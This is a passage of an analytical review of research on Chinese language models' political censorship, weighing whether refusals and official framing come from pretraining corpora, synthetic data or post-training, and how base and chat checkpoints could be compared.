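Pan and Xu considered whether different training text might explain the Chinese models' refusals. They reasoned that if Chinese-language text were the cause, a model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models.

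The researchers also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders, after checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. A shortage of money, skill or computing power would have affected both kinds of question, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap was larger on the sensitive ones.

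A third clue comes from ChatGLM, whose developers released the tested version before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused much less and gave longer answers than the three later Chinese models. Pan and Xu call this difference suggestive but add that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it.

They conclude that training data and other differences in development cannot by themselves account for the whole gap. They don't claim that training data plays no part, and they state that an observational study like theirs cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals. Even so, their argument is weaker than it looks as evidence of which training stage was responsible.

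The language test works only if Chinese training text mostly affects Chinese answers. A model uses the same weights for both languages, so framing it learned from Chinese state media may well appear in its English answers too. If the developer also filtered the English part of the corpus, the difference between languages would be even smaller. Pretraining could therefore have a large effect even if the answers differ little between languages.

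The 30 less sensitive questions have a similar problem. Pan and Xu checked them against Baidu, so they are about subjects that the censored Chinese web covers. A model trained on that web and never tuned to avoid politics would also do better on these questions than on the other 115. The difference in performance is good evidence against general weakness as the explanation, but it would appear whether the censorship came from the corpus or from post-training.

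ChatGLM's answers also don't show whether censorship was introduced in pretraining or in later chat training. The 2023 rules apply to training data as well as to answers, so if they made later models more restrictive, they could have done so at either stage.

Post-training is still the more likely source of refusals, because ChatGLM's "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information" is an assistant's phrase rather than one from ordinary web text. The data don't show which stage of training introduced the omissions and wrong answers.

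All nine models were chat models, so any difference between them combines the effects of every training stage. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their ten chat models. They based their conclusions on comparing each model's responses to different versions of a request. They say this shows which political distinctions affect refusals, but not which part of development produced them.

A filter could also have contributed, since Pan and Xu sent their prompts through programming interfaces. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's interface sometimes returns the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. But such errors were rare in their audit, and Pan and Xu almost always received some response, so visible blocking probably explains little of DeepSeek's 36%.

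Other tests have found language effects that don't fit the pattern of a small increase in Chinese. Frank reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model had clearly learned the facts, so a general lack of knowledge can't explain the refusals, although it might have had trouble recalling those facts in Chinese.

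*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, a post on Hugging Face, reports the opposite for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which refused far fewer questions in Chinese than in English. However, the roughly 95 questions had already reliably caused refusals in English, so the English refusal rate was bound to be close to 100% and the Chinese rate could hardly have been higher. A fair test would have selected the questions before seeing any answers.

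### Base and chat checkpoints on American politics

Aldahoul and colleagues studied how 43 models would answer as American voters, legislators and judges. To find out where the models' leanings came from, they directly compared the base and chat versions of Falcon 3 from Abu Dhabi, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version had to support or oppose policy proposals from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration.

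Each checkpoint answered the questions five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The researchers took the most common answer to each question and converted the full set into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the one scale that best captures how real voters' answers vary together. Negative scores are Democratic and positive scores are Republican. On the 2022 questions, self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

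The base checkpoints mostly scored near the centre, within about a point of voters who identified with neither party. The chat checkpoints scored close to strong Democrats, at about −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions.

| Pair | Move towards the Democratic end, 2022 questions | Same, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
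| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Llama was the exception, as its base checkpoint already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. Measured from zero, that is more than 60% of the chat checkpoint's leaning, so most of the leaning was there before chat training. On the 2024 questions, the base checkpoint was near the centre, which suggests that its position depends a good deal on the questions.

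Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that pretraining data is not the main source of the partisan pattern, and that post-training introduces it or greatly amplifies it. The results suggest that post-training introduced the pattern in Qwen and Falcon but amplified it in Llama in 2022. Ko cites earlier work that traced political leanings to pretraining data, so three pairs are unlikely to settle the question for models in general.

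#### Does a score near the centre mean neutrality?

A checkpoint can score near the centre for several reasons. It could have moderate positions, though no single answer could show this because the survey allows only support or opposition. Its answers could be conservative on some issues and liberal on others. Or they could depend little on the content of the questions, with the errors cancelling out.

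Aldahoul and colleagues looked at this by measuring inconsistency. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculated the variance, which for answers coded this way is

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

A model that always takes the same side has a variance of 0, and one that splits its answers evenly has a variance of 1. The median voter's variance was about 0.79, so roughly 73% of their answers were on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 81% on one side. All three base checkpoints were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the chat checkpoints were about as consistent as strong partisans.

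This confirms that the base checkpoints gave a mixture of answers, but the variance adds no information beyond the average answer, because the formula depends only on that average. A model with an average near zero must have a high variance. The variance therefore can't distinguish a model that answers at random from one that gives consistent but unusual answers.

The check on answer order is more helpful. For the three base checkpoints in the analysis, the most common answer stayed the same in more than 85% of cases when the two options switched places, compared with about half for random answers. The researchers excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base checkpoint chose whichever option came first on every question.

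The base checkpoints' answers were therefore fairly stable, but this could be because the models tend to agree with proposals regardless of their content, the problem that Ko's opposed statements address. A model with this tendency would give the same answer in both orders, and it would score near the centre if the survey contained similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. Without opposed versions of the proposals, a score near the centre means only that the answers did not line up with either party. The base checkpoint might still describe a political dispute unfairly.

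#### What the result means for censorship

Partisan leaning is separate from censorship. A model can give a full account of the Tiananmen shootings or refuse to mention them, whatever its position in American politics. The survey has no questions about subjects that the Chinese government restricts, so the Qwen result does not show whether either Qwen checkpoint is censored.

The comparison does show that post-training can change a Chinese model's political answers a great deal. Qwen moved further than the other two models on both sets of questions. But all three moved in the same direction, and their developers are in China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so demands from any one government probably didn't cause the shift. A study that found a similar change in Qwen's answers about Taiwan would have to show that the change wasn't just part of this general shift. Political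 questions about other countries would be useful controls for this, along with harmless questions about China.

### Counts for Chinese pairs

No well-known paper seems to count refusals or official framing in both the base and chat versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, GLM or Kimi, although some counts may exist in appendices, code repositories or researchers' posts. Bladon and Bent's seven pairs include Chinese models, but their test measured which country a model favours when it has to choose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the internal activations of Qwen's base and instruct versions, not their written answers.

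Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, nearly had the data needed to compare base and chat versions. They tested 25 models with downloadable weights: 17 Chinese models, four from Meta's Llama series and four that Japanese companies had built on Qwen. The questions came from a simulated compliance test that the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University published in August 2024. They used the 300 questions about overthrowing the state, harming China's security or image, and splitting the country. Each model answered every question once in Simplified Chinese, at temperature 0.5 with a 100-token limit.

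Researchers counted refusals and "reservations", which are answers with phrases such as "As an AI language model". Together, these made up 40.7% of the Chinese models' answers and 5.8% of the Llama models' answers.

| Family | Models tested | Lowest rate of refusal or reservation | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9 | 29.7% (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 67.0% (Qwen 1.5 14B) |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 34.3% (V2 Lite) | 65.7% (7B) |
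| Aquila 2 | 2 | 17.7% (34B) | 38.3% (7B) |
| Baichuan | 4 | 0% (7B) | 34.7% (13B) |
| Llama | 4 | 0% (Llama 13B) | 21.3% (Llama 2 13B) |

The results use names such as "Qwen 14B" and "Baichuan 7B", which don't show whether a model is a base or chat checkpoint. Qwen 14B was probably a chat version, because it began some answers with "As an AI assistant, I cannot provide advice". The two first-generation Baichuan models differ by almost 35 points. Post-training could explain this difference if the 7B model was a base checkpoint and the 13B model a chat checkpoint, but if both were chat models, it would have to come from something else, such as size or a change in the tuning data. The same uncertainty applies to the two Llama 2 models, at 1.3% and 21.3%.

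The average for Chinese models also depends heavily on Alibaba, which made nine of the 17. Its Qwen models average 54%, and the other eight models average about 26%. A developer's results in one study also don't predict much about its results in another. Baichuan had the highest refusal rate of any model in Pan and Xu's test, at 60%, while the four Baichuan models here ranged from 0% to 35%. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of the models.

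Many of the questions ask for help with hostile acts, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. A model with ordinary safety training might refuse this because of the false information. Ito and Takaguchi acknowledge that the boundary between censorship and ordinary safety refusals is unclear, and that Llama's refusals may reflect general Western norms. They had no matched control prompts, such as the same request about Scottish independence, which could have helped separate the two. The test also has no questions that name Tiananmen, Mao Zedong or Xi Jinping. Their keyword list did not cover official framing, and the limit of 100 tokens would cut off any that came late in an answer.

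All four Japanese models had received further pretraining on Japanese text. Two of them never refused or hedged, and the other two did so on 11% and 35.7% of the questions. One of the latter two wrote that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. The paper doesn't name the models, so readers can't check whether the ones that kept refusing started from a chat or a base checkpoint, which would help show where the refusals came from.

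#### What a first test could measure

The materials for a proper comparison are already available. Alibaba publishes base and chat versions of many Qwen models, and Pan and Xu have released their 145 questions. The 30 less sensitive questions could serve as controls for the other 115. If a chat checkpoint refused 36% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the controls, and the base checkpoint refused 5% of both, the increase in refusals would be 26 percentage points larger for sensitive questions than for controls. The 95% margin of error would be about ±16 points if the questions are independent.

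That would show that post-training added refusals specific to the topic, but it would give only a rough idea of how many. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few controls. With 115, the margin would fall to about 12 points. A researcher would also need controls that match the sensitive questions more closely, since Pan and Xu picked theirs for low sensitivity rather than equal difficulty.

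### How much do current Chinese chat models differ?

Surveys from September and October 2026 found that Chinese chat models handle the same subjects quite differently, so even a well-designed test of one Qwen base and chat pair would not show where censorship was introduced in DeepSeek or Kimi.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions about China and scored their answers from −1 to +1. Answers counted as pro-China if they agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government favourably or argued for government authority. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead. Some criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human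 rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented.

How refusals are counted can change a model's position in such a ranking. Ozerov's chart lets the reader count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. A hypothetical model that refuses 60% of questions and averages −0.2 on the rest would score −0.08 if refusals count as 0, +0.52 if they count as +1, and −0.2 if they are left out. The same answers would make the model look strongly favourable to China under the +1 option and mildly critical of it under the other two.

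Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the gap was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling the Chinese models that a US company was using them generally reduced their pro-China lean. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and it also led models to reason about which answer the test expected. Comparisons of checkpoints should therefore report the language and the chat checkpoint's system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), because a chat model may not have a single level of censorship to compare with the base model's.

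The German company Aleph Alpha published another survey on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, the company put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. Its automated grader rated between 17% and 41% of their answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Ozerov also found a high refusal rate for a different DeepSeek release.

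Western models were more balanced, ranging from 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 92% for Mistral Small. That range is almost as wide as the one among the Chinese models, so the comparison also depends on which Western model is used as the control. Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the contrast because it sells AI systems to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones, though Aleph Alpha did publish its method and sample answers.

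In one comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the Chinese party line in 17% of its answers, which complicates the use of Western models as controls. Aleph Alpha connects this result with about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that DeepSeek and Qwen models had written. Jarvis AI rightly treats the explanation as an interpretation. If it is correct, an American chat checkpoint can acquire official Chinese framing in post-training without anyone intending it.

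LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, a press release from a Swiss company that sells tools for managing AI risk, reports a third survey, which found less variety. Five leading Chinese models were at the Chinese end of the company's scale in every category of question. They reframed sensitive issues more often than they refused to discuss them. The company splits the answers of Chinese and Western models into individual claims and derives the scale from where they agree and disagree, without defining a neutral answer in advance. This method may well put the two groups at opposite ends even when the models within each group differ considerably. A model could acknowledge human rights violations in China, as GLM-5.3 Flash did, and still be closer to the Chinese end than any Western model.

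LatticeFlow AI also claims that political bias grows with model size, because Qwen 3.7 Max was closer to the Chinese end than Qwen3 32B. Those two models come from different generations, so size is only one possible cause of the difference. In Ito and Takaguchi's results for Qwen 2.5, refusals and reservations rose from 30% in the 3B model to 63% in the 14B model, then fell to 45% in the 32B model.

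A smaller study found the same variety within one set of prompts. Frank had people review 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models, and described four strategies for handling the same sensitive questions. Microsoft's Phi-4, tested for comparison, refused more as the wording became more provocative, whereas Chinese models tended to refuse a topic such as Tiananmen however mildly the question was worded. In a test of base and chat pairs, varying how provocatively each prompt is worded would help separate political censorship from general caution.

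These surveys cover a small part of the market. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had registered with the Chinese regulator by November 2025, although many probably run on the same few models. A useful first set of base and chat pairs would include a DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek's chat models refuse so often, and a model that usually answers with official framing. Refusals and official framing may come from different training stages, so tracing DeepSeek's refusals to post-training would not show where another model learned official framing.

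## Is a published base checkpoint free of chat training?

Many recent base checkpoints are not free of chat training. Their pretraining text may include instructions paired with answers, often written by an earlier chat model. Chatbot conversations have also spread across the web since late 2022, and developers' filters change the mix of the remaining text. A base checkpoint can learn to refuse from any of these, and a tester could then wrongly attribute its refusals to censored web text.

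### Instructions and synthetic text in pretraining

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, state that they mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve instruction-following, as Alibaba had done for previous Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new pretraining text. They describe the base models as "unaligned to human preferences", which is correct in the narrow sense that preference training came later. But a model trained on many instructions followed by good answers has already partly learned to respond like an assistant.

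For the next generation, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names the models involved. The chat checkpoint Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a specialist mathematics model wrote synthetic text, particularly on mathematics, code and "knowledge domains". The developers filtered this text with reward models, which score answers. They also used Qwen2-Instruct models to score the rest of the corpus and sort it by subject, so that they could include less social media and entertainment and more science and technology. Chat models therefore helped both write and select the text used to train the Qwen2.5 base checkpoint.

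The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, including "trillions" that Qwen2.5 models generated as textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code. Even two trillion would be one-eighteenth of the corpus. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model used for this was presumably a chat version, since writing a textbook on request requires following an instruction.

If Qwen2-Instruct had learned to avoid a subject, its synthetic text could pass some of that avoidance to the Qwen2.5 base checkpoint, and Qwen2.5 could pass it on to Qwen3. How much political behaviour has been passed on this way is an open question. The Chinese government's framing of events seems more likely to be passed on than refusals. A quality filter should easily catch a textbook page that contains only a refusal, but a fluent page on modern Chinese history written in the government's terms would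 look like good data.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) also used synthetic instruction-response pairs in pretraining, after a critique model had removed the weak ones. Developers outside China do similar things:

- The open project *K2-V2* (2025) has roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers in its pretraining corpus, all from a chat model of the French company Mistral.
- For the American model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web text.
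- NVIDIA distributes data in the style of supervised fine-tuning that it intends for pretraining, and *dQwen3.5* (2026) took 12% of its training tokens from the code portion.

*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts each web document into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document on average. The researchers pretrained models on these pairs instead of the documents. Such a model would be "base" in the sense that nobody had tuned it after pretraining, even though its entire corpus would consist of instructions and answers.

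### Chatbot transcripts and filtered text

A developer who adds no instruction data can still collect some by accident. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its answers, including refusals, on forums and blogs, and web crawlers copied them. So a corpus from 2024 may contain thousands of examples of an assistant declining a request in the same few phrases.

Filtering the training data can raise a base checkpoint's refusal rate without adding any refusals to the data. As a hypothetical example, suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages in which somebody asks for something dangerous. The other person helps in 900 of them and declines in 100, so a model could learn at most a 10% refusal rate from these passages. If a safety filter removes 800 of the passages with helpful replies and none of the refusals, half of the remaining 200 passages are refusals. The same thing would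 happen with politics if a filter removed frank answers about Tiananmen and kept evasive ones.

Google has described filters of this kind for its open Gemma models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports filtering the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the filtering was meant to make harmful content less likely from the pretrained checkpoints as well as the tuned ones. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing certain personal information and other sensitive data. None of this concerns Chinese politics, but it means that Western base checkpoints, the natural controls for a Chinese pair, were also trained on filtered data.

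### "Base LLMs refuse too"

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports tests in which base models refused harmful requests. Many researchers in 2024 thought that models learned to refuse only in chat tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for example, states that base models "do not refuse harmful requests".

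The researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base checkpoints (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their corresponding chat models. For LLaMA 1, the chat model was Vicuna, which is built on it. Each model always chose its most likely next token, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The Qwen base checkpoint worked with Qwen's chat template. With Gemma's template, the Gemma base checkpoint mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the labels slightly. For LLaMA, they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels and left out Vicuna's introductory sentence about a helpful assistant because it might have influenced the base checkpoint's answers.

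On average, the base checkpoints refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat checkpoints refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. With the harmless requests as controls, the added effect is

(90 − 3) − (48 − 3) = 42 points

In this test, about half of the chat checkpoints' 87-point gap was there before chat tuning. A researcher who had assumed that base checkpoints never refuse would have attributed the whole gap to chat tuning.

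LLaMA 1 was the important case because its developers had collected the web text before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base checkpoints often refused the way a chatbot does. Removing the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that the earlier paper had linked to refusals, stopped them from refusing but didn't stop LLaMA 1. This fits the idea that the newer models had learned from chatbot text. But Kissane and colleagues warn that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could explain the contrast equally well.

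#### Were these pure base models?

In the comments on the post, one reader suspected that the developers had given the checkpoints some safety tuning before release. Another quoted the passages on instruction data and filtering from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 reports and argued that such models are far from traditional base models. The commenters disagreed about whether the training text could still be described as internet text, though nobody disputed that the models had learned from it by predicting the next token.

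Qwen 1.5 had no such disclosure, so the argument about it relied on a remark about "previous Qwen models" in its successor's report. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to the post's limitations.

LLaMA 1's results were harder to explain this way. A further test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates ChatGPT. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, it refused 13% of the harmful requests. With Vicuna's introduction about a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, though many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The commenter who had blamed filtering then withdrew that as the general explanation, but still thought filtering and chatbot text could plausibly account for much of the eloquence of newer refusals.

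Another possible, simpler explanation is that a base checkpoint predicts what a character labeled "assistant" would do next, and assistants in ordinary writing sometimes decline requests, especially harmful ones. One commenter pointed out that it would probably predict fewer refusals from a henchman. On this view, a base checkpoint's refusal rate depends partly on the character that the prompt suggests, and the jump from 13% to 100% supports that. The post is therefore good evidence that base checkpoints can refuse, but weak evidence about how often any particular one does. It also cautions against relying on the exact rates.

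The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer base checkpoints may refuse more or less often. The test also used harmful requests rather than politically sensitive questions. A base checkpoint that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still describe the Tiananmen shootings, so the results are not direct evidence about political refusals.

### What this does to the subtraction

The added effect correctly measures what changed after the published base checkpoint, but a tester can misinterpret it by treating that checkpoint as a model trained only on the web.

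Suppose a model trained only on web text would refuse sensitive questions 1 percentage point more often than control questions. The developer adds synthetic text from an earlier, censored chat model to the training data, and the gap rises to 16 points in the published base checkpoint and 41 points after chat tuning.

| Invented example | Gap between sensitive and control refusals |
|---|---|
| Web text only (never published) | 1 point |
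| Published base checkpoint | 16 points |
| Chat checkpoint | 41 points |

The subtraction gives an added effect of 25 points. It misses another 15 points that come from the synthetic text, which carried the results of an earlier model's post-training, so assistant training accounts for 40 points in total. A tester who attributes the base checkpoint's gap to the web corpus will conclude that censored web text has an effect of 16 points, when its real effect is 1 point.

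The middle step can also have the opposite effect. Adding synthetic text from a model that discusses Chinese politics freely might reduce official framing in the base checkpoint, which would make the web text look less biased than it was.

General caution distorts the comparison much less, because it raises refusal rates on both the sensitive requests and the controls, so it mostly drops out of the gap between them. This only works while the rates have room to change. If a base checkpoint already refuses 97% of the sensitive requests and 95% of the controls, the gap can hardly grow, whatever the effect of chat tuning. A cautious model may refuse nearly that often when asked for help with a protest or a leaflet, so plain factual questions are safer to use.

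A developer who builds on the base checkpoint inherits all 16 points wherever they came from, but their origin affects how to remove them. Refusals learned from synthetic text may need only modest counter-training, since the facts could still be in the weights.

### Checking a base checkpoint for chat training

Nobody outside the company can observe the first row of that table for a Qwen model, but researchers can look for signs that it differs from the second.

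The cleanest control is a base checkpoint whose corpus predates chatbots. If one trained on Chinese text from before November 2022 already used official framing, text from ChatGPT or its successors could not be the cause of its framing. LLaMA 1 and Pythia made the same argument possible for harmful requests. Such a checkpoint can show that official framing can arise without chatbot text, but it can't measure how much chatbot text contributes to a 2026 model, which differs from the older one in size, data and nearly everything else.

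One quick test is to give the base checkpoint a question in the chat template. If it answers and ends its turn, it has probably trained on text in that format. Failure is much weaker evidence that it saw no instruction data, because such data needn't use the chat markers. The pairs in *FineInstructions*, for example, have the plain labels "Instruction" and "Answer". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* got gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this test, even though Qwen3's developers report a very large amount of synthetic questions and instructions in its pretraining data.

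It can be unclear whether a published base checkpoint has had chat training. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" but adds that it trained the chat template's control tokens so that other developers can fine-tune the model efficiently without adjusting its vocabulary. The obvious way to train these tokens is on text that contains them, which would mean chat-formatted examples, but the model card doesn't describe the text. The card also lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", though this may be left over from a shared form, since the card for a post-trained Qwen3.8 model has the same line. A Hugging Face user asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received instruction tuning, safety alignment or mid-training on chat data, but the question had no public reply as of July 2026.

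Stock phrases are better evidence. If a base checkpoint responds to a plain transcript with "As an AI language model", it has almost certainly learned from chatbot text, because people seldom wrote that sentence before chatbots did. A tester can also measure the probability of the phrase's opening tokens, without waiting for it to appear in a sample, and compare sensitive prompts with controls. A higher probability on questions about Tiananmen than on matched questions about other countries would point to topic-specific refusals from a chatbot. The tester can't tell whether the phrase came from the developer's synthetic data or from somebody's blog, unless the model goes on to name itself as a particular assistant. The phrase's absence proves little, since a developer can delete stock phrases with a simple search, and a synthetic textbook wouldn't contain them anyway.

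Intermediate checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. Open projects such as OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, publish weights saved during training. A researcher can run the same prompts on a series of these checkpoints and plot the refusal gap. A gap that jumps when mid-training starts points to the data added at that stage, while one that grows slowly from the beginning points to the main corpus. If the corpus is open, the researcher can then search it for the passages responsible. Even early checkpoints may have been trained on text written by chat models, though. *K2-V2* describes its approach to synthetic data in pretraining as conservative compared with mid-training, but the pretraining corpus includes the 950 billion words of chat-written questions and answers.

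This method can establish that a given kind of data produces refusals and roughly how much of it is needed. Qwen's and DeepSeek's data may be quite different, though, so the method can't show what happened inside those models unless their developers publish their own checkpoints.

A controlled training run would answer the question most directly. *FineInstructions* used a suitable design, pretraining 1.8-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens from either original documents or instruction-answer pairs made from them. If someone repeated this with a censored chat model writing the pairs, any additional refusals or official framing in the model trained on the pairs would have to come from the rewriting. Models of that size retain less political history than large ones, so the test would suit refusals better than detailed factual accounts.

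### Which 2026 models have a published base checkpoint?

The comparison requires base weights, which Alibaba, one of the leading Chinese developers, has published for part of its 2026 range. Besides the 9B base model, it has released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, Qwen3.5-2B-Base and Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, whose model cards carry the same note about trained control tokens. A researcher can therefore run the full comparison on a 2026 Qwen model with a fairly small machine, but has to treat the base checkpoint as one that may have been trained on chat data.

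In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first downloadable model in its top "Max" class. Qwen describes them as the post-trained model. Qwen's release list on GitHub includes no base checkpoint for Qwen3.8 or for the Qwen3.6 models released in April. Such checkpoints could still exist, because the list also omits the Qwen3.5 base checkpoints. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

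A Qwen3.5 base checkpoint isn't a reliable stand-in for Qwen3.8's base model. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, but that doesn't mean the two share weights. The new flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the largest Qwen3.5 model in the release list. If the two models answered questions about Taiwan differently, the cause could be new pretraining data, greater size or post-training, but anyone treating them as base and chat versions of the same model would attribute the whole difference to post-training.

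Alibaba's model cards answer this question only for Alibaba's models. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, researchers have to find a base checkpoint of that exact model on its developer's page. DeepSeek published base weights for V3.1, for instance, but those can't serve as the baseline for V4. If the developer has released only the chat checkpoint, researchers can still study its answers and internal activations, but they can't calculate the effect added since the base checkpoint.

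## How does a censored corpus show up in a base checkpoint?

A base checkpoint trained on a censored corpus can lack facts, over-represent official viewpoints, or both. A corpus of government statements about Tiananmen would still include the fact that something happened there in June 1989, but a model whose corpus never mentioned a minor dissident would have no view of him.

Neither effect necessarily produces a refusal. The base checkpoint may repeat the official account of Tiananmen and invent a plausible career for the dissident. A tester who counted only refusals would record none in either case and might conclude that pretraining had introduced no censorship.

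GPT-4o illustrates the problem, although it is a chat model. It refused none of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics. But *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its answers to questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and an automated judge rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 84% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant no difference between the languages.

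### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues measured how much official text reaches a training corpus. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of an official article. Two research assistants checked samples of the weakest matches, and the stricter one judged that about 86% involved copying.

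About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages matched, or 1.64%. Pages about football and the weather matched at close to that rate, but pages that named political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3.28% and 23.98%. The corpus-wide average can therefore greatly understate the share of official text on the subjects that a censorship test covers. Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who dropped all of those sites would still keep most of this text.

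Most of the matched pages contained passages of official text among other material, so official text makes up a smaller share of the words than of the pages. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. Match rates were higher when Waight and colleagues used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of state television's evening news.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. Western developers also train on Common Crawl, so a Western base checkpoint may have some official framing too, particularly in Chinese. Using it as the control for a Chinese base checkpoint would then understate the effect of state media on the Chinese one.

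Word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model, give more direct evidence that a censored corpus changes what a model learns. They represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Ahmed and colleagues recount that Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained one set of embeddings on Baidu Baike, a mainland Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets associated concepts that the Communist Party censors with very different adjectives. Word embeddings have no chat training, so the difference must come from the text, although the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship.

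Waight and colleagues used a memorisation test to look for state media in the undisclosed training data of commercial models. They selected about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of official text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

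This test would work better on a base checkpoint, because continuing text is what it does. Waight and colleagues had to leave out an average of 63 official phrases because the commercial models refused to complete them. A base checkpoint would probably refuse far fewer. A tester could also run the same phrases through the base and chat checkpoints of a Chinese model. If the base checkpoint completed many more of them, the official text would have to be in the pretraining data.

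### Training an open model on state media

Finding official text in a corpus doesn't show how much it changes a model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a base checkpoint from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained three versions on different Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
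- general web pages from CulturaX, with official text removed and a similar length.

They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They then tuned every checkpoint on the same set of English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 model with the same instruction tuning but no extra pretraining.

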